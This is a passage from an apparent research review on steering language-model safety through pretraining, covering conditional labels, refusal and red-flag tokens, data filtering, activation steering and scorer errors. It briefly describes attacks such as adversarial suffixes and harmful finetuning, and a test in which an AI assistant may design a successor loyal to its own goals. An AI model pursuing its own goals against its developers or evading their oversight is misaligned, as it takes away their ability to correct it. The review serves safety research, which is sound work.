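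Switching to labels also made the models noticeably worse, in both misalignment and ability, for about the first 100 million tokens. That is nearly a third of the shorter run but only 6% of the longer one. A model from standard pretraining has no "good" and "bad" tokens, so the researchers had to add them. They tried to make the change less abrupt by giving each new token the average of the existing embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network) plus a little random noise. A developer who expected to add labels later could reserve the tokens in advance, or write the labels in plain words as the NVIDIA team did.

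The researchers also reset the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Training usually lowers it over time, and resetting it is normal in finetuning. It is hard to tell whether the reset helped, because larger updates let a model adapt faster but can also disturb what it has already learned. On the private-data task, the 50% run used a fifth of the pretraining learning rate and twice the batch size, so the model made fewer and smaller updates per token. This difference can't fully explain the advantage of early labels, because on the toxicity task the settings were the same as in pretraining and there was still a gap.

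The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual way of correcting a finished model. Korbak and colleagues tried it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but excluded it because the results weren't competitive with their other finetuning. So they showed that early labels beat late labels in a 124-million-parameter model, but not that they beat the best correction a developer could make afterwards.

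They gave late training a generous share of the training budget. They point out that other researchers had spent between 0.1% and 1.6% on finetuning, far less than 10%. But those researchers used carefully chosen examples, while the late-label models continued training on an ordinary corpus.

Gehman and colleagues' experiment fits the same pattern, since brief training with labels hardly made GPT-2 less toxic. But this experiment, too, used few labels as well as introducing them late.

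### Refusal tokens and red-flag tokens

Other researchers have used special tokens only in finetuning. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) wanted to let developers adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it. They finetuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on answers that began with either a "refuse" or a "respond" token.

After this training, the model predicts from a user's request which token should come first. The developer chooses a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the program writes the "refuse" token if

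p(refuse | request) > T

A lower threshold produces more refusals. The token usually leads to a refusal because the two appeared together in training, but this isn't guaranteed. Developers can also use a separate token for each reason to refuse and adjust each kind of refusal independently.

Many of these refusals are unrelated to harm, because Jain and colleagues also wanted the model to decline questions that are incomplete or rest on a false premise. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model explains that H. G. Wells wrote it if the threshold is low, but answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952 if the threshold is high.

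The main training set had about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which are acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones. When the researchers included the contrast examples, training with the tokens gave a better trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals than training without the tokens.

A refusal token depends on the request, so it offers little protection once someone has got the model to start a harmful answer. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) put the token inside the answer instead. They finetuned three open models, including Llama 3.2 3B, to produce a "red flag" whenever the answer is harmful or about to become so.

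For each harmful answer in the training data, the program picks a random position i, usually near the beginning. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log π(flag | request, answer before position j), for k ≤ j ≤ i

where k is the earliest position at which the developer wants a flag. This raises the probability of the flag at every position from k to i. For the harmfulness tag, by contrast, the ideal probability never exceeds about 5%.

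Two further terms keep the model's other behaviour close to the original's by penalising the KL divergence between the finetuned model and the original, both on harmless conversations and on the rest of the harmful answer after the flag. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to replace its answer with a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues think this damages its abilities less than ordinary safety training, which replaces the whole answer.

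The company running the model watches the flag's probability and can withhold the answer when that probability passes a limit, which was 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Users never see the flag. The method doesn't work if users have the model's weights, because they can ignore the flag and read the answer.

### Tagging in pretraining or only in finetuning

Maini and colleagues describe their harmfulness tag as an extension of these two methods to pretraining, and they tested whether adding it that early matters. They trained one model with the tag in pretraining and another with the tag only in instruction tuning, following standard pretraining. After benign finetuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 8% for the model with early tags and about 30% for the one with late tags.

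Maini and colleagues conclude that tagging in finetuning is brittle. But they used their own tag in the late model, without the threshold from the work on refusal tokens or the extra terms from the work on red flags, so the 30% does not measure how well either method works.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a way to recover safety after later finetuning. They stored the changes that produce the red flag in a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights that a developer can add to a model or remove from it. After a simulated attacker finetuned the model on about 100 harmful examples, they added the module again, and they report that this restored a significant amount of safety. A company that lets customers finetune its models could do the same, so the effects of late training don't have to survive later finetuning if the company can reapply them.

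The gap between 8% and 30% also overstates the effect of timing, because the two models differed in more than the tag. The model with early tags had also trained on rephrased text, refusals and moral education. Without any tag, those changes had already lowered ASR to 23.0%. It is fairer to compare each model with a similar one that had no tag:

| When the model met the tag | ASR without the tag | ASR with the tag | Reduction |
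|---|---|---|---|
| Only in finetuning | 38.8% | about 30% | 9 points, or 23% |
| In pretraining and finetuning | 23.0% | about 8% | 15 points, or 64% |

The early tag's advantage shrinks from 22 points to about 6, which is still large relative to the starting rate. Some of the remaining advantage may come from SafeBeam, since Maini and colleagues don't state whether they also used it for the model with late tags.

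Here too, the models differ in how much tagged data they were trained on. The early model had tags throughout a pretraining corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens and again in finetuning, while the late model had them only in a small share of its instruction data. A cleaner test would take the model trained on rephrased text, refusals and moral education, add the tag only in finetuning, and use SafeBeam for both models.

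### Starting after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining

Several of the same researchers later varied the starting point within pretraining in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until the researchers added rephrased text, refusals, moral education and tagged unsafe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The model labelled 100% trained on safe text throughout. The researchers also trained a set of models without tags.

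This design tests whether the safety measures work better from the first token or after a period of training on harmless text. The researchers compare starting with harmless text to how people learn, since children usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. The design doesn't test unlearning, because no model in it trained on unlabelled unsafe text before switching to the safety measures.

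The best starting point depended on whether the researchers generated text with ordinary sampling or with SafeBeam. These were the starting points with the lowest ASR:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety finetuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| With adversarial suffixes | little difference | 20% or 60% |

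An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often meaningless, that a program optimises until the model is likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".

In the SafeBeam column, the earliest start mostly does best. This may be because SafeBeam relies on the model's estimate of the tag's probability, which should be better in a model that has seen tags for longer. But the model that started at 0% also saw the most tags, so its lead could come from quantity alone, as in the 2023 experiment. The suffix results are harder to explain by either timing or quantity, since the model with the most tags was not the most robust.

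With ordinary sampling, the amount of safety material can't fully explain the results, because the model that started at 0% had the most but was not the safest. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn the basics of language and general facts before it can make good use of safety material, and that an earlier start might teach it only shallow rules. They didn't test this hypothesis.

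In the abstract, the researchers recommend starting between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining for ordinary sampling, and they describe the benefit as clearest after benign finetuning. But after such finetuning, the attack success rate was lowest with a start at about 20%, and the graph's caption lists 0% and 20% as the good choices. A developer who expects others to finetune the model has little reason to wait until 60%.

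These differences are also more uncertain than the graphs show. The error bands for ordinary sampling cover five rounds of generating text from the same model. They don't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining, which took six to seven days on 32 H100 processors for each model. A modest difference between introducing the labels 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining could therefore be chance.

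#### What changed inside the models

The researchers also examined how the models represent safe and unsafe text. They fed each model passages from the web and recorded its final-layer activations at the last token. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether a passage was safe. They trained the probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, labelled according to GPT-4o-mini's safety scores.

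Starting earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate. The effect was slight without tags and clearer with them, and the model that had tags from the beginning separated the two best. The trends were similar in the first and middle layers, although the separation was weaker.

This fits the good SafeBeam results for an early start, but it doesn't explain the results with ordinary sampling, where the model with the clearest separation was not the safest. A probe shows that a model's internal activity carries information about safety, but not that the model uses this information when it writes.

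#### Refusals and general ability

With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% of pretraining complied with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset slightly more often than those that started later. With SafeBeam, starting early led to slightly more refusals but also more helpful answers. The researchers think this is because a model that learned the tag early applies it more accurately, so SafeBeam discards fewer good continuations.

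General ability was also a little higher with an early start. These are the average scores on seven tests, with the results for the factual questions of TriviaQA shown separately:

| Start of the safety measures | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| 100% (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

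Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from TriviaQA. The rephrased text may have preserved facts that safe text alone lacked, but adding rephrased text slightly lowered TriviaQA scores in the original *Safety Pretraining* experiments. The models in the timing study answered without seeing any examples, so their scores may partly depend on how readily they gave a short answer in the expected form.

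### Late correction of toxicity in 2026

Methods for correcting finished models have developed since 2023. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared finetuning, instructions in the prompt and three forms of activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it generates text. One form adds the average difference in activity between toxic and non-toxic sentences to the activity at each new token, pushing the model towards non-toxic text. The researchers tested four models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, each as a base model and as an instruction-following assistant.

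To measure toxicity, they used prompts designed to provoke it and had a large language model grade the output. Its grades matched those of human raters exactly for 172 of 200 texts. Every form of steering removed more toxicity than finetuning or prompting did, often by a wide margin, but finetuning and prompting were better at making a model write about a given subject. It seems easier to add something to a model's output with finetuning or prompting than to remove something, as one would expect if behaviour from pretraining is hard to unlearn.

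The finetuning was very light, though. It ran for 30 steps on 455 examples of a toxic prompt with a harmless continuation, and changed only a small set of added weights. By comparison, Korbak and colleagues' shortest run used about 330 million labelled tokens. The poor result is therefore weak evidence of what longer or better finetuning could achieve.

Steering worked less well in larger models and much less well in assistants than in base models, although it usually reduced an assistant's toxicity at least slightly. It also often made text repetitive. One model that was supposed to write about carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Macocco and colleagues measured this loss of fluency when adding subjects, not when removing toxicity, so detoxification may affect fluency differently. None of their models had labels in pretraining, so we can't tell from these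 results whether early labels would have done better than steering.

### Timing in models above 2 billion parameters

The three experiments that compare early and late labels or tags used models with 124 million or 1.7 billion parameters. Work on larger models has tested either early or late labels, but not both. NVIDIA's model with 8.3 billion parameters had toxicity labels throughout pretraining, while Llama-3 8B received its refusal tokens only in finetuning. The two projects had different aims and tests, so comparing their results wouldn't show the effect of timing.

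Indirect evidence suggests that timing may matter more as models grow. Research cited by Korbak and colleagues indicates that larger models are more resistant to forgetting, which would make unlearning harder. The decline of steering with model size also supports this expectation. However, NVIDIA's 1.3-billion-parameter model needed a smaller share of labelled text than its 357-million-parameter model. If larger models also learn faster from labels introduced late, a short labelled phase at the end of pretraining might be enough.

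A direct test would not be very expensive for a large developer. The computation needed to train on a fixed number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to model size, so repeating one of the 600-billion-token runs with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about a month on the same 32 processors. To test unlearning as well as timing, at least one model would have to train first on unlabelled text, including unsafe passages, and later on labelled text.

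## Is it better to label undesired text or to delete it?

Labelling worked better than deletion in most of the direct comparisons, including Korbak's on toxicity and private data and NVIDIA's with the non-toxic label in place. Deletion did better in Korbak's comparison on code style and in the brief extra training by Gehman and colleagues. Most other research on deletion doesn't include a model trained with labels, so it shows the benefits and drawbacks of deletion but not how labelling would have done on the same data.

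The case for labelling is that deletion removes useful text along with the offensive parts. A model that has rarely read an insult may also be worse at recognising one or at answering a hostile user sensibly.

The case for deletion is that conditional training keeps knowledge in the model whatever the label. That is useful for facts about Paris, but a drawback if the text explains how to make a virus more dangerous, because the label only makes the model less likely to output this knowledge unprompted.

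### What does deleting toxic text cost?

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the drawbacks of deleting text with unusually strict filters. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Only 0.6% of C4's documents reach the usual threshold of 0.5, so even the mildest filter removed a lot of text that few readers would call toxic.

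| Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on clean text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Loss is the negative log probability the model gives each token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. Clean text here means documents that score below 0.1, and toxic text means those that score 0.5 or more.

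The mildest filter hardly changed the loss on clean text, and on non-toxic prompts it achieved more than half of the strictest filter's reduction in toxicity. The model trained with the strictest filter typically gave each token of clean text about 16% less probability than the standard model did, and each token of toxic text about 60% less. Its overall loss was close to that of a standard model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss also rose unevenly, with larger increases for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English.

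The NVIDIA experiments did not show how much of INST's lead over filtering came from its stricter threshold for clean text. Welbl's filter used a threshold of 0.1, the same limit as NVIDIA's non-toxic label, and lowered toxicity probability by roughly 48% over all prompts. NVIDIA's filter, with a threshold of 0.5, averaged a 17% reduction, and INST averaged 61%. The comparison is rough because the models, corpora and versions of Perspective differ, but it suggests that the threshold explains a large part of the lead.

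Welbl and colleagues also tried screening the model's output instead of filtering its training data. A separate classifier checked up to four continuations of each prompt and accepted the first that looked safe, or the least toxic if none did. Toxicity probability fell to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones, lower than with the strictest training-data filter. Screening can require up to four times as much generation, and it protects only users who get the text through the developer's system.

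Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, also measured how well models trained on filtered text could recognise toxicity. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, then finetuned each one on tests of toxicity detection and question answering. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4:

| Perspective threshold | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
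|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

(Their version of C4 still contained documents with words from a standard list of obscenities, which the usual version excludes. The thresholds therefore don't correspond to Welbl's.)

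Deletion weakens detection, but only slightly until the filter becomes strict. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and detection by less than 2%. Detection fell further at the stricter threshold of 0.3, mostly because of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. The score on DynaHate's final round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on another test, ToxiGen, fell by less than a point. Welbl and colleagues also found a modest drop. A toxicity classifier that used their model's internal activity had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.78 with the standard model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one.

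The inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, produced the best toxicity detection even though the model trained on less data, so exposure to toxic text seems to help a model recognise it. But a developer who needs a detector for a discussion forum can train a separate model, without making the one that writes to users more toxic.

The cause of the losses in question answering is less certain. Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models were trained on less data, and they didn't train a comparison model with the same amount of text removed at random. Toxicity filters also remove some good writing. In the Pile, the books contained far more profanity and sexual content than average, but a quality classifier rated them highly. Leaving out the books removed 7% of the data and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter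 did on C4.

### Can toxic training data make a model easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for adding toxic text on purpose. Their reasoning depends on how networks represent concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a network's internal activity. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some of these directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i by its entanglement:

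Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here v is the unit vector in a concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if v is at right angles to every other concept's direction, and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap, pushing a model away from toxicity also disturbs what it writes about medicine.

In a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but became less so as the researchers added examples of them. A cleaned corpus contains little toxic text, so by analogy, a model trained on it should separate toxicity poorly from other concepts.

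To test this in a language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan text, up to 25% of the total. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual attention heads, small components of the network. With 25% 4chan text, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of the heads reached high accuracy. This supports the idea, but the average effect is small, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of entanglement.

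The researchers then used activation steering on 30 heads to push the model away from toxicity. They found that 10% 4chan text worked best. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column:

| Training data and method | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, uncorrected | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
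| C4 and 4chan, uncorrected | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 and 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 and 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| MEDA labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was much easier to correct on ToxiGen, but its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts nearly disappeared as steering got stronger. With medium steering, it had about the same toxicity and loss as the clean model with strong steering. Li and colleagues write that the 4chan model with weak steering outperformed all the baselines. However, on RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model with strong steering had a lower toxicity score but also a higher loss.

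Finetuning results also favoured keeping some toxic text in the training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the model trained on clean data and 13.0 for the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary finetuning on good examples, the difference was only about two points.

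The last two rows of the table compare labels with clean data, but they are a poor test of labelling. Li and colleagues don't state how much toxic text the labelled models trained on. If the models trained only on C4, they had very few examples from which to learn what the toxic label meant. Li and colleagues also describe MEDA as putting the scorer's actual value in each label, which had worked much less well than using two fixed values in NVIDIA's experiments.

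Without correction, the 4chan text raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by almost half. Steering can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it can leave it out. The results therefore favour keeping toxic text only if the developer will correct the model and control how people use it. They also don't show that the text should be left unlabelled. In the 2026 study of when to start safety measures, the model trained with harmfulness tags from the start separated safe from unsafe text best, so labels may help produce the clear representation that Li and colleagues want.

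### Deleting dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted documents from training data to keep models from learning about dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons. They were concerned with models whose weights anyone can download and finetune. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without these documents, and measured this knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts.

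Their filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms and passed them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. Because the topic was narrow, the researchers could delete nearly all of it without any visible loss of unrelated abilities.

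The researchers then simulated an attack by finetuning the models on text about the deleted topic. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps at most. This is the best evidence for deletion, because finetuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model already has, but a filtered model must learn the subject from the beginning.

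The protection has limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the models saw in training, so a determined attacker could presumably use more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined finetuning with dangerous information in the prompt.

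O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a model with labels. Such a model would probably have done much worse in their test, because conditional training teaches a model to predict the dangerous documents as well as it can. Finetuning would then only have to change when the model uses that knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies deletion to individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the removal version, they replaced every medical token with a single placeholder. In the loss masking version, they left the medical tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them.

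Deletion had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with one thirtieth of the computation. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token removal as after a leading method for making an already trained model forget a subject.

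To test whether a model that knows little about medicine is harder to control on medical questions, the researchers finetuned the largest models to refuse such questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

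### Missing knowledge and avoided language

Removing toxic text from the training data seems to make toxicity harder to detect and correct, but removing medical words made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The 2026 paper explains this contrast by distinguishing a capability that a model should lack from a manner of speaking that it should avoid.

Examples of toxic text help a model recognise toxicity, because toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words. "Nobody should rent to them" contains no unusual word, so a model trained on filtered data has seen every word in it and has to judge what the words mean together. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so if a developer removes medical text from the training data, the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse medical questions.

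Two other results fit this explanation. A model trained on the 22% of documents that passed Welbl's strictest filter still had a toxicity probability of 0.41 on toxic prompts, so a model can still form insults from the remaining text. In the medical experiment, simple classifiers could use the filtered models' internal activity to separate medical from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so the models had learned to detect an unfamiliar subject without learning its content.

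The distinction between knowledge and style doesn't explain why refusal training worked so badly after whole medical documents were deleted, since the missing capability was the same. This is probably because medical words remained scattered through other documents, so the model couldn't treat unfamiliar words as a clear signal to refuse. Loss masking also left the words visible, and it didn't improve refusals either. How completely deletion removes a subject's vocabulary may therefore matter as much as whether the target is knowledge or style.

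Welbl's and Longpre's filters both reduced toxic output substantially. Deletion may make undesired language harder to detect and correct later, but the evidence is mixed. Filtering reduced detection slightly, training on 4chan text helped a lot on some tests, and Maini's model trained only on safe text complied with more harmful requests after further finetuning. Harmful requests also combine both problems, because the developer wants the model not to know certain instructions and to decline politely when someone asks for them.

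The distinction is still useful to developers. A model shouldn't learn private phone numbers or methods for making weapons, and deleting them from the training data protects against later finetuning in a way that labelling can't. The model should learn to recognise rudeness and careless code without producing them by default, and labels let it learn from examples of both.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

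A developer can also leave the undesired text as it is and add documents that show what to do instead. *Safety Pretraining* did this with its refusals and moral education, but combined them with several other changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested addition and deletion separately in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI systems make a language model more likely to behave badly as an AI assistant.

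The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For the filtered model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described other intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the web text. For two other models, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

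The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and asked it to pick one of two actions. In one question, the assistant has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any finetuning:

| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
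| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Deletion helped here, even though the target was a behaviour. It reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions, while adding good examples reduced them by 36. The filter had also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the filtered model had little text of any kind about AI to learn from. The good examples, by contrast, often showed an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it.

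The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the first set of questions, with about 2,800 good examples for each question. The result on the second set is more convincing because those questions had no matching documents. All the questions still had the same two-choice format. Picking at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model chose the better action only a little more often than chance. The test measures which action a model picks in response to a short description, and the model might act differently in a long task with real tools.

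The advantage remained after finetuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also chose better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li's argument that exposure to bad text can make later correction easier.

Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the average on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, with the largest drops in science questions and physical common sense. When the researchers instead added the examples in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the average was 47%, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After finetuning, misaligned choices were only slightly more frequent than with examples throughout (15.2% against 13.2%). The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

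Tice and colleagues did not train a model on labelled text, which would have meant marking each existing story as showing good or bad conduct. They did combine filtering with good examples, and the result was about the same as with good examples alone. They still see a use for deleting text that could help a model evade oversight, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning.

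## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Labelling and deletion both depend on a scorer, and every scorer makes mistakes. It can label toxic text "good" or harmless text "bad". A conditional model learns to imitate everything labelled "good", including the toxic text that the scorer missed.

### How errors limit the reduction in toxicity

In an invented example, 4% of a corpus's sentences are toxic, and the scorer labels 95% of the clean sentences and 10% of the toxic ones "good". Out of 100,000 sentences, the "good" text contains 91,200 clean sentences and 400 toxic ones, so 0.44% of it is toxic, about a ninth of the rate in the whole corpus. A model that imitated the "good" text perfectly would also write toxic sentences 0.44% of the time, and neither more training nor a larger network would lower that rate.

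If q is the share of sentences that are toxic, m the share of toxic sentences labelled "good", and k the share of clean sentences labelled "good", then

p(toxic | good) = q × m / (q × m + (1 − q) × k)

The table changes one error rate at a time:

| Toxic sentences labelled "good" (m) | Clean sentences labelled "good" (k) | Toxic share of "good" text | Clean share of "bad" text |
|---|---|---|---|
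| 10% | 95% | 0.44% | 57% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.22% | 56% |
| 20% | 95% | 0.87% | 60% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.42% | 21% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.52% | 84% |

Missed toxic sentences matter most, because halving them halves the toxicity of the "good" text, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% hardly changes it. False alarms, which are clean sentences labelled "bad", mainly affect the "bad" text. In the first row, more than half of that text is clean.

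When toxic text is rare, the reduction is roughly k/m, where k is the share of non-toxic sentences labelled "good" and m is the share of toxic sentences labelled "good". A stricter threshold therefore helps only if m falls by a larger proportion than k. Korbak's threshold labelled about 5% of sentences "good". With k at 5%, a ninefold reduction would require labelling only about 0.5% of toxic sentences "good".

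Real scorers also tend to miss particular kinds of text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which takes background knowledge to understand. They also cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A strict threshold can make the effect of these errors worse. Under Korbak's threshold, an ideal conditional model would produce any insult the scorer can't recognise 20 times as often as it appears in the corpus.

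Perspective may also miss toxicity in long texts. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit. If this was already true when the NVIDIA team scored its 2,000-token samples, each label reflected only about the first 6% of the text. The limit might also explain why one of the team's documents got a much higher average score after they split it in half, since Perspective would then also have scored the first 501 characters of the second half.

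### Combining two scorers

Missed toxic text does the most damage, so a developer can accept more false alarms in order to miss less of it. Safety Pretraining did this by using the higher of its two scores. If two scorers each had the error rates in the first row of the table and made their mistakes independently, only 1% of toxic sentences would get past both, and the toxic share of the "good" text would fall from 0.44% to 0.05%.

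Maini and colleagues tested their scorers on web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 (safe) to 5. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe pages that a scorer finds. For the first recall figure, pages with a score of at least 1 count as unsafe, and for the second, only those with at least 3 do. F1, which also takes false alarms into account, is averaged over the six possible scores.

| Scorer | Recall, score 1 or more | Recall, score 3 or more | F1 |
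|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight classifier | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier | 10% | 26% | not given |
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | not given |

The combination finds more unsafe pages than either scorer alone, but it still misses a quarter of those with a score of 3 or more. It would have missed only 15% if the scorers' mistakes were independent, so they must tend to miss the same pages. These figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini rather than with people. If GPT-4o-mini misses a kind of harm, this test doesn't penalise a scorer for missing it too.

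The drawback is more false alarms. Among the other models that Maini and colleagues tried, Llama 3.1-8B gave an article about motorised sunglasses a score of 4 for self-harm and radiation, and a small version of Qwen gave a page of Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for illegal activity. Safety Pretraining rewrites pages that score 3, which probably does little harm. But it turns pages that score 4 into refusals, so false alarms at that level could teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

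### Grading a model with the scorer that labelled its data

A model can look better than it is if the same scorer labels its training text and grades its output, as in the experiments by Korbak and colleagues. In the invented example, the scorer would flag 8.4% of a standard model's sentences, some toxic and some harmless. It would flag none from a perfect conditional model, because that model only writes sentences the scorer would label "good". Toxicity would seem to have disappeared, although 0.44% of its sentences would still be toxic.

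The thirteenfold drop in toxicity that Korbak and colleagues measured may therefore include some improvement that exists only in the scores. Detoxify labelled single sentences in training but graded whole passages, so the test wasn't quite circular. But a model that had learned to produce toxic text that Detoxify misses would keep much of its advantage when graded on passages. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem across the field. When one tool both selects the training data and grades the result, the grading repeats the tool's mistakes instead of revealing them.

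A second scorer avoids this circularity but also flags some harmless text. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would flag 8.4% of the standard model's sentences and 5.4% of the perfect conditional model's, so a ninefold reduction in toxic sentences would look like a reduction of about a third. Only 7% of the sentences it flagged from the conditional model would really be toxic, compared with 43% of those from the standard model, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged text when toxic text is rarer.

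### What human raters thought of detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to rate text from their detoxified models. The models combined up to three methods: filtering the training data, screening the output, and PPLM, a form of activation steering. For each combination, the researchers selected 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. They included many with high Perspective scores and corrected for this when calculating averages. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt.

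On average, human ratings matched Perspective's scores on which models were less toxic, so the scores reflected real progress. They were much less reliable for individual texts from the detoxified models. Welbl and colleagues found that people considered far fewer of the continuations scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores implied. The gap widened as the detoxification got stronger, and after the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives.

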